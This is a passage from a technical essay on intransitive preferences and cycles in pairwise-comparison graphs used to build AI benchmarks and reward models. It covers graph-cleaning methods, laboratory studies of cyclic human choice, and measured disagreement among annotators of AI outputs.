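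Missing comparisons lower the limit further. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) proves that an estimated order can still be close to the true one when each pair is compared only with some probability. But if nobody compares two responses that are adjacent in the true order, the other comparisons can't show which is better. If a builder includes each pair independently with probability one half, all three adjacent pairs among four responses get a judgment only one time in eight.

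### Which errors leave a cycle

Reversing a single edge in a correct, complete order creates exactly d − 1 cycles of three, where the edge joins two responses d places apart. If X is the better response and Y the worse, the reversed edge runs from Y to X. Each of the d − 1 responses Z ranked between them loses to X and beats Y, so Y over X, X over Z and Z over Y form a cycle. A response ranked above both X and Y beats both, and one ranked below both loses to both, so neither can complete a cycle.

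For neighbours, d − 1 is zero, which is why a slip between them can't be detected.

If X and Y are two places apart, the error creates one cycle, so it can be detected. But deleting any of the cycle's three edges breaks it, so when all the margins are equal, a builder has only a one-in-three chance of deleting the erroneous judgment. If X and Y are three or more places apart, the error lies on at least two cycles that share no other edge, so it is the only edge whose deletion alone removes every cycle.

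The number of pairs in each situation depends on how many responses there are:

| Responses | Error leaves no cycle (d = 1) | Error visible but ambiguous (d = 2) | Error identifiable (d ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| 19 | 18 | 17 | 136 |

With four responses and a single wrong judgment, cycles alone are enough to identify the error only if it is between the best and the worst response. People are unlikely to confuse those two and more likely to confuse the best with the second best, which changes the answer to a best-of-4 question without creating a cycle.

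Margins can help with the ambiguous cases, since wrong majorities tend to be narrow. With three responses, five judgments per pair and a flip rate of 0.3, the majority graph matches the true order 58.6% of the time and contains a cycle 13.6% of the time. If the builder deletes the weakest edge of the cycle and breaks ties at random, this recovers the true order in about half of the cyclic cases, raising the overall success rate from 59% to 65%. In the remaining 27.7% of cases, about twice as many as have cycles, the graph is wrong but has no cycle, so cleaning can't detect or correct the error.

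### Edges on many cycles

Real graphs contain several errors, and a correct edge may lie on a cycle because another edge is wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that wrong edges will still tend to lie on more cycles than correct ones. They use this argument to justify Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), their method for cleaning an AI judge's verdicts during training.

Let p be the probability that a judgment is right. A wrong edge between responses d places apart forms a cycle with a given response between them if the other two judgments are both correct, which happens with probability p². Liu and colleagues therefore expect a wrong edge to be on about (d − 1)p² such cycles. A correct edge can be on a cycle only if there is an error elsewhere, and they expect it to be on at most (n − 2)p(1 − p). When d is close to n, the ratio of the first number to the second is roughly p/(1 − p), which is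 2.3 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 9 at a flip rate of 0.1.

They add that the inequality holds for any d above zero, but this is wrong for neighbours. Counting every possible third response gives these expected numbers of three-cycles:

- wrong edge: (d − 1)p² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)
- correct edge: (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)

The difference is (d − 1)(2p − 1). For ten responses and a flip rate of 0.3, it works out as follows:

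| Places apart | Cycles through a wrong edge | Cycles through a correct edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 3.92 | 0.72 |

The argument therefore works well for large errors but does not help with neighbouring items. The advantage of a wrong edge over a correct one is again d − 1, scaled down by the noise in the other judgments.

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with 8 to 12 items and flip rates from 0.1 to 0.3. On average, 85% of the edges their method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of edges picked at random. The share rose from 76% with eight items to 92% with twelve. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they put it at 50–70% without explaining the difference. These figures don't measure what share of the errors the method deleted. The simulated errors followed the theory's assumptions, so the simulations can't show whether real judges make such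 errors. The smallest graphs had eight items, twice as many as a best-of-4 prompt.

### Discarding whole graphs

A builder with many graphs of the same items could throw out the inconsistent ones instead of repairing them. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) do this to rank language models in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They reword each prompt several times, have an AI judge compare the models' answers to each version, and keep the graphs with the fewest cycles.

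Their theory assumes a true order of n items and independent errors at a single flip rate f. Without any filtering, the majority vote recovers the whole order with a probability that approaches 1 for large n if the number of graphs is above

4 · ln n / ln(1 / (4f(1 − f)))

If the number of graphs falls short of this by any fixed percentage, the majority graph almost certainly contains a cycle when n is large. At a flip rate of 0.3, the formula gives 32 graphs for four items, 53 for ten and 68 for nineteen. The theorem holds only in the limit of large n, but these numbers nearly match the direct calculation for PGED.

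Keeping only graphs without any cycle halves the threshold, because filtering makes some of the surviving judgments more accurate. At a flip rate of 0.3, a judgment is right 70% of the time before filtering. In a surviving graph, this rises to 81% for items two places apart in the true order and 88% for items three places apart, but stays at exactly 70% for neighbours. Huang and colleagues also prove that, below the halved threshold, even the most likely order given the surviving graphs almost certainly reverses some pair of neighbours.

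The halved threshold counts only the graphs that remain after filtering. With four items and a flip rate of 0.3, 46% of graphs have no cycle, so a builder would need to collect about 35 to keep 16, slightly more than the 32 needed without filtering. With ten items, only about one graph in 86,000 has no cycle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the waste but argue that extra graphs from an AI judge are cheap, and that a milder filter could keep graphs with a few cycles. With human annotators, the builder would have to pay for the discarded graphs too.

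### Close pairs and easy pairs

Most of these results assume the same flip rate for close and obvious pairs. If annotators get an easy pair wrong 10% of the time, three votes bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5%, but a close pair that they get wrong 45% of the time needs around 270. Huang and colleagues extend their threshold to unequal flip rates, and the closest pairs then determine how many judgments a builder needs.

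Unequal flip rates also change which edge should go. In their 2009 paper, Braverman and Mossel derive the weight that leads to the most likely order when judgments differ in reliability. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the votes are if u is better than v than if v is better than u. For a margin of m votes on a pair with flip rate f, this comes to

m · ln((1 − f) / f)

If all pairs have the same flip rate, the logarithm is constant and the plain margin works just as well. When flip rates differ, the weight of a vote depends on the pair. For example, a vote has a weight of 2.20 on a pair with a flip rate of 10%, but only 0.41 on one with a flip rate of 40%. A margin of 1 on the easy pair is then stronger evidence than a margin of 5 on the hard one, so deleting the edge with the smaller margin would be a mistake. However, a builder rarely knows each pair's flip rate in advance.

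### When the truth contains a cycle

PGED's theorem assumes that the true graph has no cycles. In Condorcet's example, extended to three equally large groups, the population's majority preferences form a cycle. But each pair viewed alone looks the same as a true preference that is flipped one third of the time, so no test of a single pair could distinguish disagreement between the groups from noise.

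Huang and colleagues note that their result for majority voting applies to any underlying graph, including a cyclic one. If the true preferences form a cycle, majority voting recovers it given enough judgments, and cleaning then removes a true preference. They describe the filtered ranking in this case as the closest transitive approximation. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that TCR may remove valid preferences when intransitivity is genuine.

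The approximation can be arbitrary when the groups are equal in size. The three margins then differ only because of which annotators happened to take part, so each edge is equally likely to be the weakest. If a builder repeated the annotation with new people, the two cleaned graphs would rank the same response first only a third of the time.

Hu and colleagues take the improvements from cleaning in their experiments as a sign that most cycles are noise. Most of their response-selection benchmarks, though, used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A correct answer to such a problem is better than an incorrect one whatever the judges think, but there may be no comparable fact about which of two poems is better.

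### A bias that everyone shares

The most important assumption is that errors are independent. Braverman and Mossel remark that their proofs can be adapted to dependent errors, as long as each judgment remains more likely to be right than wrong whatever the other judgments are. A shared bias violates this condition, because it leads most annotators to make the same mistake on some pairs.

Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. Response D is long and confident and cites a source that doesn't exist. The annotators are in a hurry and don't check the source, so they like D best, but they judge the other three correctly. Their majority graph has the order D, A, B, C. Three of its six edges are wrong, but it has no cycle, so PGED deletes nothing. Extra annotators with the same habit would only increase the margins of the wrong edges.

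Cleaning can even make such a graph worse. If a few of the annotators who compare B with D do check the source, B might win by a margin of 1. D still beats A by 3 because of the consistent error, and A beats B by 5. These three edges form a cycle, and the weakest is B over D. Cleaning deletes that edge, although it is correct, and restores the order D, A, B, C. Two of the six edges were wrong before cleaning, but three of the six pairs are in the wrong order afterwards.

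A low number of cycles is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5–9% of prompts when AI models compared four responses per prompt. Random errors at a flip rate of only 2–3% would produce about that many. But the judges may have chosen the better response less than 97% of the time, because Liu and colleagues' p covers only random errors, not consistent biases such as a preference for longer answers.

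Huang and colleagues have the same reservation about their own method. They call a graph's consistency "an internal reliability criterion rather than a validity guarantee", and warn that a judge with a stable preference for a position, a style or longer answers may still produce a consistent graph. Finding such a bias takes evidence from outside the graph, which in the example would mean looking up D's source.

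## Laboratory experiments: are people's cyclic preferences errors?

Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether one person's preferences can really be cyclic. Most of the cycles in their experiments could come from people choosing with some randomness. A minority of participants produced cycles that are harder to explain this way, mainly when researchers had designed the options to provoke cycles. Participants usually chose between gambles, and never between AI responses.

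### Three marriage partners

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued partly from experimental evidence that utility theory, which gives each option a single value, misdescribes many people's preferences. In the experiment, 62 college students chose once from each pair of three imaginary marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students (27%) preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and none showed the opposite cycle.

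The direction has a simple explanation. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Anyone who picks the partner who is better on two of the three attributes will always produce this cycle.

But random choice explains the results just as well. 39 students chose X over Y, 57 chose Y over Z, and 33 chose Z over X. Suppose that every student picks X over Y with probability 39/62, picks Y over Z with probability 57/62, and tosses a coin between X and Z. This model predicts about 18 cycles in the observed direction and one in the other, even though no student in it has a settled cyclic preference. Because each student answered each pair only once, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

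### How many cycles chance produces

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out a baseline for such counts. They counted circular triads, which are sets of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. If item i wins w_i of its comparisons and there are n items, then

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of possible triples. In a consistent triple, exactly one item beats both others, and an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting the consistent triples leaves the cyclic ones.

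A person who tosses a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average:

| Items | Triples | Expected from coin tosses | Maximum | Chance that coin tosses leave no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 120 | 30 | 40 | about 1 in 10 million |

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the fraction of the maximum possible number of circular triads that occur. In the earlier four-response example, where A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D, the responses have 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, which gives one circular triad and a coefficient of 0.5. Coin tosses would also produce one circular triad on average, so with four responses the count reveals very little about an annotator. With ten responses, it easily distinguishes a careful annotator from one who clicks at random.

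Beating the coin-toss baseline shows only that a person's choices aren't pure chance. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how many errors the person made. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that reversing one pair in an order of 102 items can create one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two items are.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles, not to measure how common they are. He had in mind a rule like the one used by the judge described earlier, who picks the more accurate response unless the difference in accuracy is small.

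His main experiment used five gambles, a to e, ranging in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble's card showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, and between a and e by probability.

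He selected his participants for this pattern. In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times from each of the four neighbouring pairs and from the pair of a and e. To continue, a student had to favour the higher payoff in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and favour e over a. Eight students (44%) passed, compared with the 16% expected if they had chosen at random. A student with the consistent order b, c, d, e, a would also have passed, so passing didn't require a cycle.

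The spacing of the gambles mattered too. When Tversky gave 36 other students the same test, 13 met the criterion with the original gambles but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability between gambles. If students had chosen by coin toss, between 5 and 6 would be expected to meet it.

Over five weekly sessions, the eight selected students chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six had cyclic majority choices. Participant 1 favoured the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but picked gamble e over gamble a 85% of the time. In an interview afterwards, Participant 4 described the rule accurately. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

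Another experiment used imaginary college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Of 36 undergraduates, 15 passed a similar selection, and Tversky then tailored the applicants' profiles to the size of difference that each student seemed to ignore. Each of the 15 chose three times between every pair of five profiles. Of all the triples, 30.7% were cyclic. Tversky expected 19.9% if the students had transitive preferences but chose with some randomness, while his rule predicted 30.2%. However, the instructions said that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is close to suggesting the rule.

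### Two tests that allow for randomness

Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x over y. The condition is:

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½

This is the same as requiring that the majority graph of one person's repeated choices have no cycle. Condorcet's three rankings therefore violate the condition even if one person holds a different one on each of three days.

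Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes. Her preferences are consistent on any given day, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Their alternative is a mixture model. At each moment the person has one consistent ranking, but it may differ from one choice to the next. P(x, y) is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. Any single ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". When the person must pick one option from each pair, averaging over rankings gives the triangle inequalities:

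1 ≤ P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2

For up to five options, probabilities that satisfy these inequalities for every triple can always come from some mixture of rankings. The two tests often disagree:

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Sum | Triangle inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% | violated | 2.00 | satisfied |
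| A second adviser | 90% | 90% | 30% | satisfied | 2.10 | violated |
| Fixed order A, B, C, with errors | 95% | 95% | 25% | satisfied | 2.15 | violated |
| Tversky's participant 1 (gambles a, c, e) | 70% | 60% | 85% | violated | 2.15 | violated |

The third row is from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024). It describes a person who has one fixed, transitive order but makes mistakes on 5% of the choices between neighbours and 25% of those between A and C. This person's choices violate the triangle inequalities, so a violation doesn't prove a cyclic preference either. But someone with a fixed order can violate them only by making more mistakes on the pair that is furthest apart, which is normally the easiest to choose between.

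Participant 1 fails both tests, but with only 20 choices per pair, the sum of 2.15 has a standard error of about 0.17. The sum is less than one standard error above the limit, so a person who satisfies the inequalities could easily produce it.

### The reanalysis and the new data

Tversky calculated that five of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong reference distribution, and only one violation remained significant once they corrected it. When choices violate an inequality, the closest probabilities that satisfy it lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the usual chi-square test doesn't apply.

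Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to the same data, using a test designed for such boundaries. Six participants fell outside the limits, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01). Another had p = 0.05. Participant 1 violated six of the twenty inequalities, but by so little that p was 0.34.

They then repeated the experiment without selection. Eighteen students at the University of Illinois chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of five gambles. One set contained Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, one had cash gambles with equal expected values, and one offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 23 satisfied every inequality and only two, both from the same student, violated them significantly. At a 5% significance level, two or three false alarms would be normal.

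The test can detect cycles. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers whose probabilities lay outside the limits, it detected 77% of them. But they drew those choosers evenly from everything outside the limits, so many would have been extreme. The test may well detect a smaller share of people whose preferences are only slightly cyclic.

Random choices can also fit the mixture model perfectly. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair has a sum of 1.5 for every triple, which is well within the inequalities. One student's choices among the gambles with equal expected values fitted the model perfectly, yet 49 of 200 triples were cyclic, almost exactly the 50 expected from coin tosses. That fit is compatible with the student having a consistent ranking at every moment, but there may have been no stable ranking to recover.

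### Replies and newer tests

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected to assuming that people draw a new ranking for every choice, and to testing only the overall proportions. Someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. Every proportion would be 50%, so the triangle inequalities would hold, although this person never has a consistent ranking. Birnbaum's alternative, the "true and error" model, is tested on complete patterns of answers. It assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a session and that each answer may be a slip, so repeating the questions helps to separate slips from true preferences.

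Butler and Pogrebna collected suitable data in 2018 by giving 100 people eleven sets of three gambles and asking for each choice twice. In the set with the most cycles, 26 people gave the same cyclic answers both times. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, writes that Birnbaum's reanalysis generally supports the original evidence for cycles. Birnbaum's result is somewhat more convincing because he had been sceptical of earlier findings.

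Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had conflicting results. *Risky decision making: testing for violations of transitivity* cites three that didn't reproduce his pattern. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor summarise a review of six replications, which found that many participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. Part of the conflict is probably over what counts as evidence of cyclic preferences, since a mixture of consistent rankings can also produce such violations. *Transitive Mate Preferences* returned to May's subject with repeated choices between potential romantic partners. Four models without cyclic preferences all fitted the choices better than four models that allowed them.

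Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added response times, in a working paper that reanalyses two older experiments on gambles with 60 and 30 participants. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and they make fewer mistakes then, so a cycle made up of fast choices is unlikely to be a string of errors. Their test concludes that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit t,

P(x, y) · F(x, y)(t) ≥ P(y, x) · F(y, x)(t)

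where F(x, y)(t) is the share of choices of x over y that took no longer than t. In words, x must be at least as frequent as y among the choices made within any time limit. If choice speed depends only on strength of preference, and errors average out to zero, no transitive preference with random errors can produce a cycle in which every pair passes the test.

The test could determine every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in one experiment and 54% in the other. Of those, 20% and 9% were real cycles for the median participant. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider the matter settled, but their theorem assumes the choice frequencies are known, and the smaller experiment had only 20 choices per pair. One cycle they present as proven includes a preference that the participant expressed in 12 of 20 choices. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven half of the time, so the conclusion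 depends heavily on the response times.

One common pattern in these data ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. Participants repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a lot more money. If both directions occur, a benchmark builder can't correct for cyclic preferences by assuming they all follow one rule.

### From gambles to AI responses

AI responses also involve trade-offs, for example between accuracy, length and tone. Tversky showed that such trade-offs can produce cycles even when a judge ignores nothing. Suppose an annotator compares responses one attribute at a time, and a large difference counts for more than several small ones. She squares each difference, keeps its sign and adds up the results. Three responses have these scores:

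| Response | Accuracy | Concision | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A is two points more accurate than B but one point worse on each of the other attributes, so A wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. B beats C and C beats A by the same amount. If she had added up each response's scores, all three would have tied at 6. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, this way of comparing rules out cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) uses similar non-linear comparisons to argue that a rational person's preferences need not be transitive.

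He also expected people to compare in this way more often when they see the options one attribute at a time. An annotation form may therefore encourage cycles if annotators must judge which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, and then which is better overall.

Stable cycles are probably rarer in a benchmark than in the laboratory. In Tversky's experiments, every gain on one attribute came with a loss on another, and the steps were small. Real responses often differ in overall quality, and if one is better on every attribute, neither his rule nor the squared differences can rank it below the other. Where stable cycles occur, they are likely to involve responses of similar overall quality, which annotators also most often confuse by accident.

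Testing one annotator's preferences properly would be expensive. Five responses make ten pairs, so judging each pair twenty times takes 200 judgments for a single prompt. Repeated judgments would also be a problem because people remember a text more easily than a gamble. Response times would be hard to use because long answers take longer to read, whichever answer the annotator prefers.

The triangle inequalities can, however, be useful with a crowd. In the first example of a preference graph, the votes were 4 to 1 for A over B, 4 to 1 for B over C, and 3 to 2 for C over A, so the winning votes total 11. If the same five people judged all three pairs and each had a consistent ranking, the winning votes could total at most 10, so at least one person must have contradicted herself. For the five annotators with firm orders in the later example, the winning votes were 4, 3 and 3, which total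 exactly 10. If different people judge each pair, a total slightly above the limit can also arise by chance.

Part of the noise comes from the question format, which requires people to pick one option even when they see no difference between the two. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting them answer that they are indifferent. An annotator who can call two responses equal has less reason to guess, and guesses can create cycles.

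### Keeping cycles instead of removing them

If some cycles are real, a model could represent them. Economists do this with a function v(x, y), which gives the strength of the preference for x over y. The function only has to satisfy v(x, y) = −v(y, x). A model with one score per option is the special case v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), which can't produce a cycle.

The general preference model that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 applies the idea to AI responses by giving each one a vector instead of a single score. With two-dimensional vectors of length 1, the strength of the preference is the sine of the angle from one vector to the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that strength into a probability of winning. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

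Such a model can fit accidental cycles as easily as real ones, so it needs enough judgments to tell them apart. It also doesn't provide the best response needed for best-of-N accuracy or the ranking needed for Kendall's tau. A builder could still keep a cycle in the answer key and measure pairwise accuracy. In the example with A, B and C above D, a reward model that gives each response one score could then get at most five of the six pairs right, while a model that compares responses directly could get all six.

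## Observed disagreement among annotators of AI outputs

In two studies from 2026, people who compared the same pair of AI-generated videos chose the same one 67% of the time in one study and 77% in the other. Carelessness explains part of the disagreement, but people also read vague instructions differently and want different things from an output. If a benchmark's builder treats all disagreement as error, the benchmark's labels will look more certain than the votes justify.

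### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is how often two people who judge the same pair of outputs give the same answer. The five annotators in the earlier example, who had firm orders over A, B, C and D, form ten pairs of people. On a 4–1 vote, six of those ten pairs agree, so raw agreement is 60%. It is 40% on a 3–2 vote and 100% on a unanimous one. The six votes were 4–1, 3–2, 3–2, 5–0, 4–1 and 4–1, so average raw agreement is 60%.

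That sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement expected from chance, which is the sum of the squared shares of each possible answer. Kappa is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Suppose the annotators answer "left" or "right", and each side gets 15 of the 30 votes. Then P_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and if P_o is 0.6, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2.

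Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, which is 0.4 here. D_e is the chance that two votes drawn at random from all 30 differ, which is 15/29 = 0.517. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.517 = 0.23. Alpha is useful in practice because it still works when some pairs have more votes than others.

Both statistics depend on which side of the form each response appears on. If the form always showed the alphabetically earlier response on the left, the left side would win 22 of the 30 votes. P_e would rise to 0.61 and kappa would fall to −0.02, even though the annotators' preferences were the same. Builders should therefore randomise the sides, and readers should be careful when comparing kappas from different studies.

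### Measured rates

Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, had seven people compare 750 pairs of videos, which six AI models had generated from 50 prompts. Three annotators judged every pair and the other four judged between 50 and 150 each, giving 2,696 votes in total. They had to pick a winner each time. Mean agreement between two annotators was 66.9%, and alpha was 0.273. If both answers were equally common, 66.9% agreement would normally mean an alpha of about 0.34. The reported alpha may be lower because the mean includes pairs of annotators who had few videos in common.

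Agreement looks somewhat higher in the video benchmark from *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), but the sample is small. Three computer-vision researchers compared 540 pairs of videos, and all three judged only 30 of those pairs. They could pick a winner or call the two videos about the same. All three gave the same answer on 19 of the 30 pairs (63.3%, 95% confidence interval about 46% to 78%). When two annotators both picked a winner, they picked the same one in 57 of 74 cases (77.0%).

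Fleiss' kappa was 0.36. The same level of agreement would give a kappa of about 0.5 or more if left and right had won equally often, so one side probably won most of these 30 comparisons.

The samples for text are much larger. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

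The weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences in preference strength more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had rated each response separately. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw kappa was 0.489, though on a different scale.

Slips and real divisions of opinion lower agreement in the same way, so none of these numbers is a flip rate. The WORLDJEN figure of 66.9% is equally consistent with people who share every preference but slip on 21% of their votes and with people who never slip but are divided 79 to 21 on every pair.

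### What the disagreement consists of

A retest can help separate slips from differences in preference. One WORLDJEN annotator judged all 750 pairs a second time and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them, which a slip rate of about 5% per judgment would explain. If all annotators had the same preferences and slipped that often, they would also agree with one another 89.7% of the time, but they agreed only 66.9% of the time. By this estimate, slips account for about 10 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement, and differences between people account for most of the rest.

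However, this is only one annotator, an expert and co-author who may have remembered some of the videos. The others could easily have been less consistent.

Near-ties are another source of disagreement. In the same study, annotators could say that a video was slightly, clearly or much better, and individual annotators used "slightly" for 17% to 44% of their votes. But these labels also reflect how people use a scale. For example, one annotator chose "much better" for 5% of the pairs and another for 63%. Scoring the labels 1, 2 and 3 and using them as edge weights in a preference graph would give one full-time annotator's average vote 1.4 times the weight of another's.

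Annotators can prefer one of two responses even when both have the same rating. Wang and colleagues found an overall preference for one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

To find out what people disagree about, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and listed likely causes. Several causes can apply to the same pair. These were among the most common:

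| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotation errors. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators or test them again. They could, for example, attribute a disagreement to a difference in length when the deciding vote was a misclick. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The disagreements in the row on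 errors may not reflect preferences at all, since an annotator may have missed a false statement.

MSBench offers some independent evidence that taste contributes to disagreement. Five people rated videos on eleven criteria. The reliability of their average rating was 0.97 for whether the requested transition between shots appeared, but only 0.68 for aesthetic quality.

Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can look exactly like a difference in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would give the same answers on a retest, so repeating the questions can't reveal the problem, but interviewing annotators or rewriting the criteria might.

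One study's main concern is that people sometimes have no preference at all. It examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers, and found 44 cases where somebody scored the same answer more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The study classifies 57% of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% as preferences that people made up on the spot.

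These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content. They counted a changed rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about.

### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their raters scored how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 100, rather than choosing between two responses. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

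If 17 prompts were 18.6% of the total, the total would be about 91. If the two counts together were 18.6%, it would be about 150. The 18.6% may therefore combine both comparisons, in which case filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

A larger problem is that the researchers measured inconsistency without repeating questions. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully rated one question about privacy as harmless and another as dangerous would therefore look inconsistent. The less consistent half also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so filtering them out may remove noise but may also remove people with a more permissive view.

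Real retests are fairly cheap. The same paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In its example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Even so, 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of self-agreement. For an annotator whose true rate is 90%, the standard error is almost 7 percentage points.

### How a 60/40 split becomes one label

Suppose each prompt in a benchmark has two correct responses, one brief and one detailed. 60% of users always choose the brief response, and 40% always choose the detailed one. Two users picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected from random voting, even though every user has a firm preference.

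The builder asks five random users about each prompt and records the majority choice. The brief response wins with probability 68%. With 101 users per prompt, it wins 98% of the time. Two reward models, one that always scores the brief response higher and one that always scores the detailed response higher, would get these results:

| | Always prefers brief | Always prefers detailed |
|---|---|---|
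| Share of users who agree with it | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy, five votes per prompt | 68% | 32% |
| Accuracy, 101 votes per prompt | 98% | 2% |

More votes make the answer key a more accurate record of what the majority wants, but scores based on that key then exaggerate the differences in how many people each reward model would satisfy. A gap of 20 percentage points among users becomes a gap of 96 percentage points on the leaderboard.

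Removing cycles doesn't help with this disagreement. If 60% of the annotator population ranks three responses from shortest to longest and the other 40% ranks them from longest to shortest, the population's majority preferences follow the first order and contain no cycle. The other remedies act on pairs, on annotators or on the label itself.

### Dropping the pairs people disagree on

Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a zero. They then filtered the results:

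1. Keep the three most similar votes on each pair.
2. Discard the pair if those three votes are more than 2 points apart. This removed 10% of the pairs.
3. Average the three votes and round to the nearest whole number. Discard the pair if the result is 0, as it is for −1, −1 and 1. Another 22% had a result of 0.

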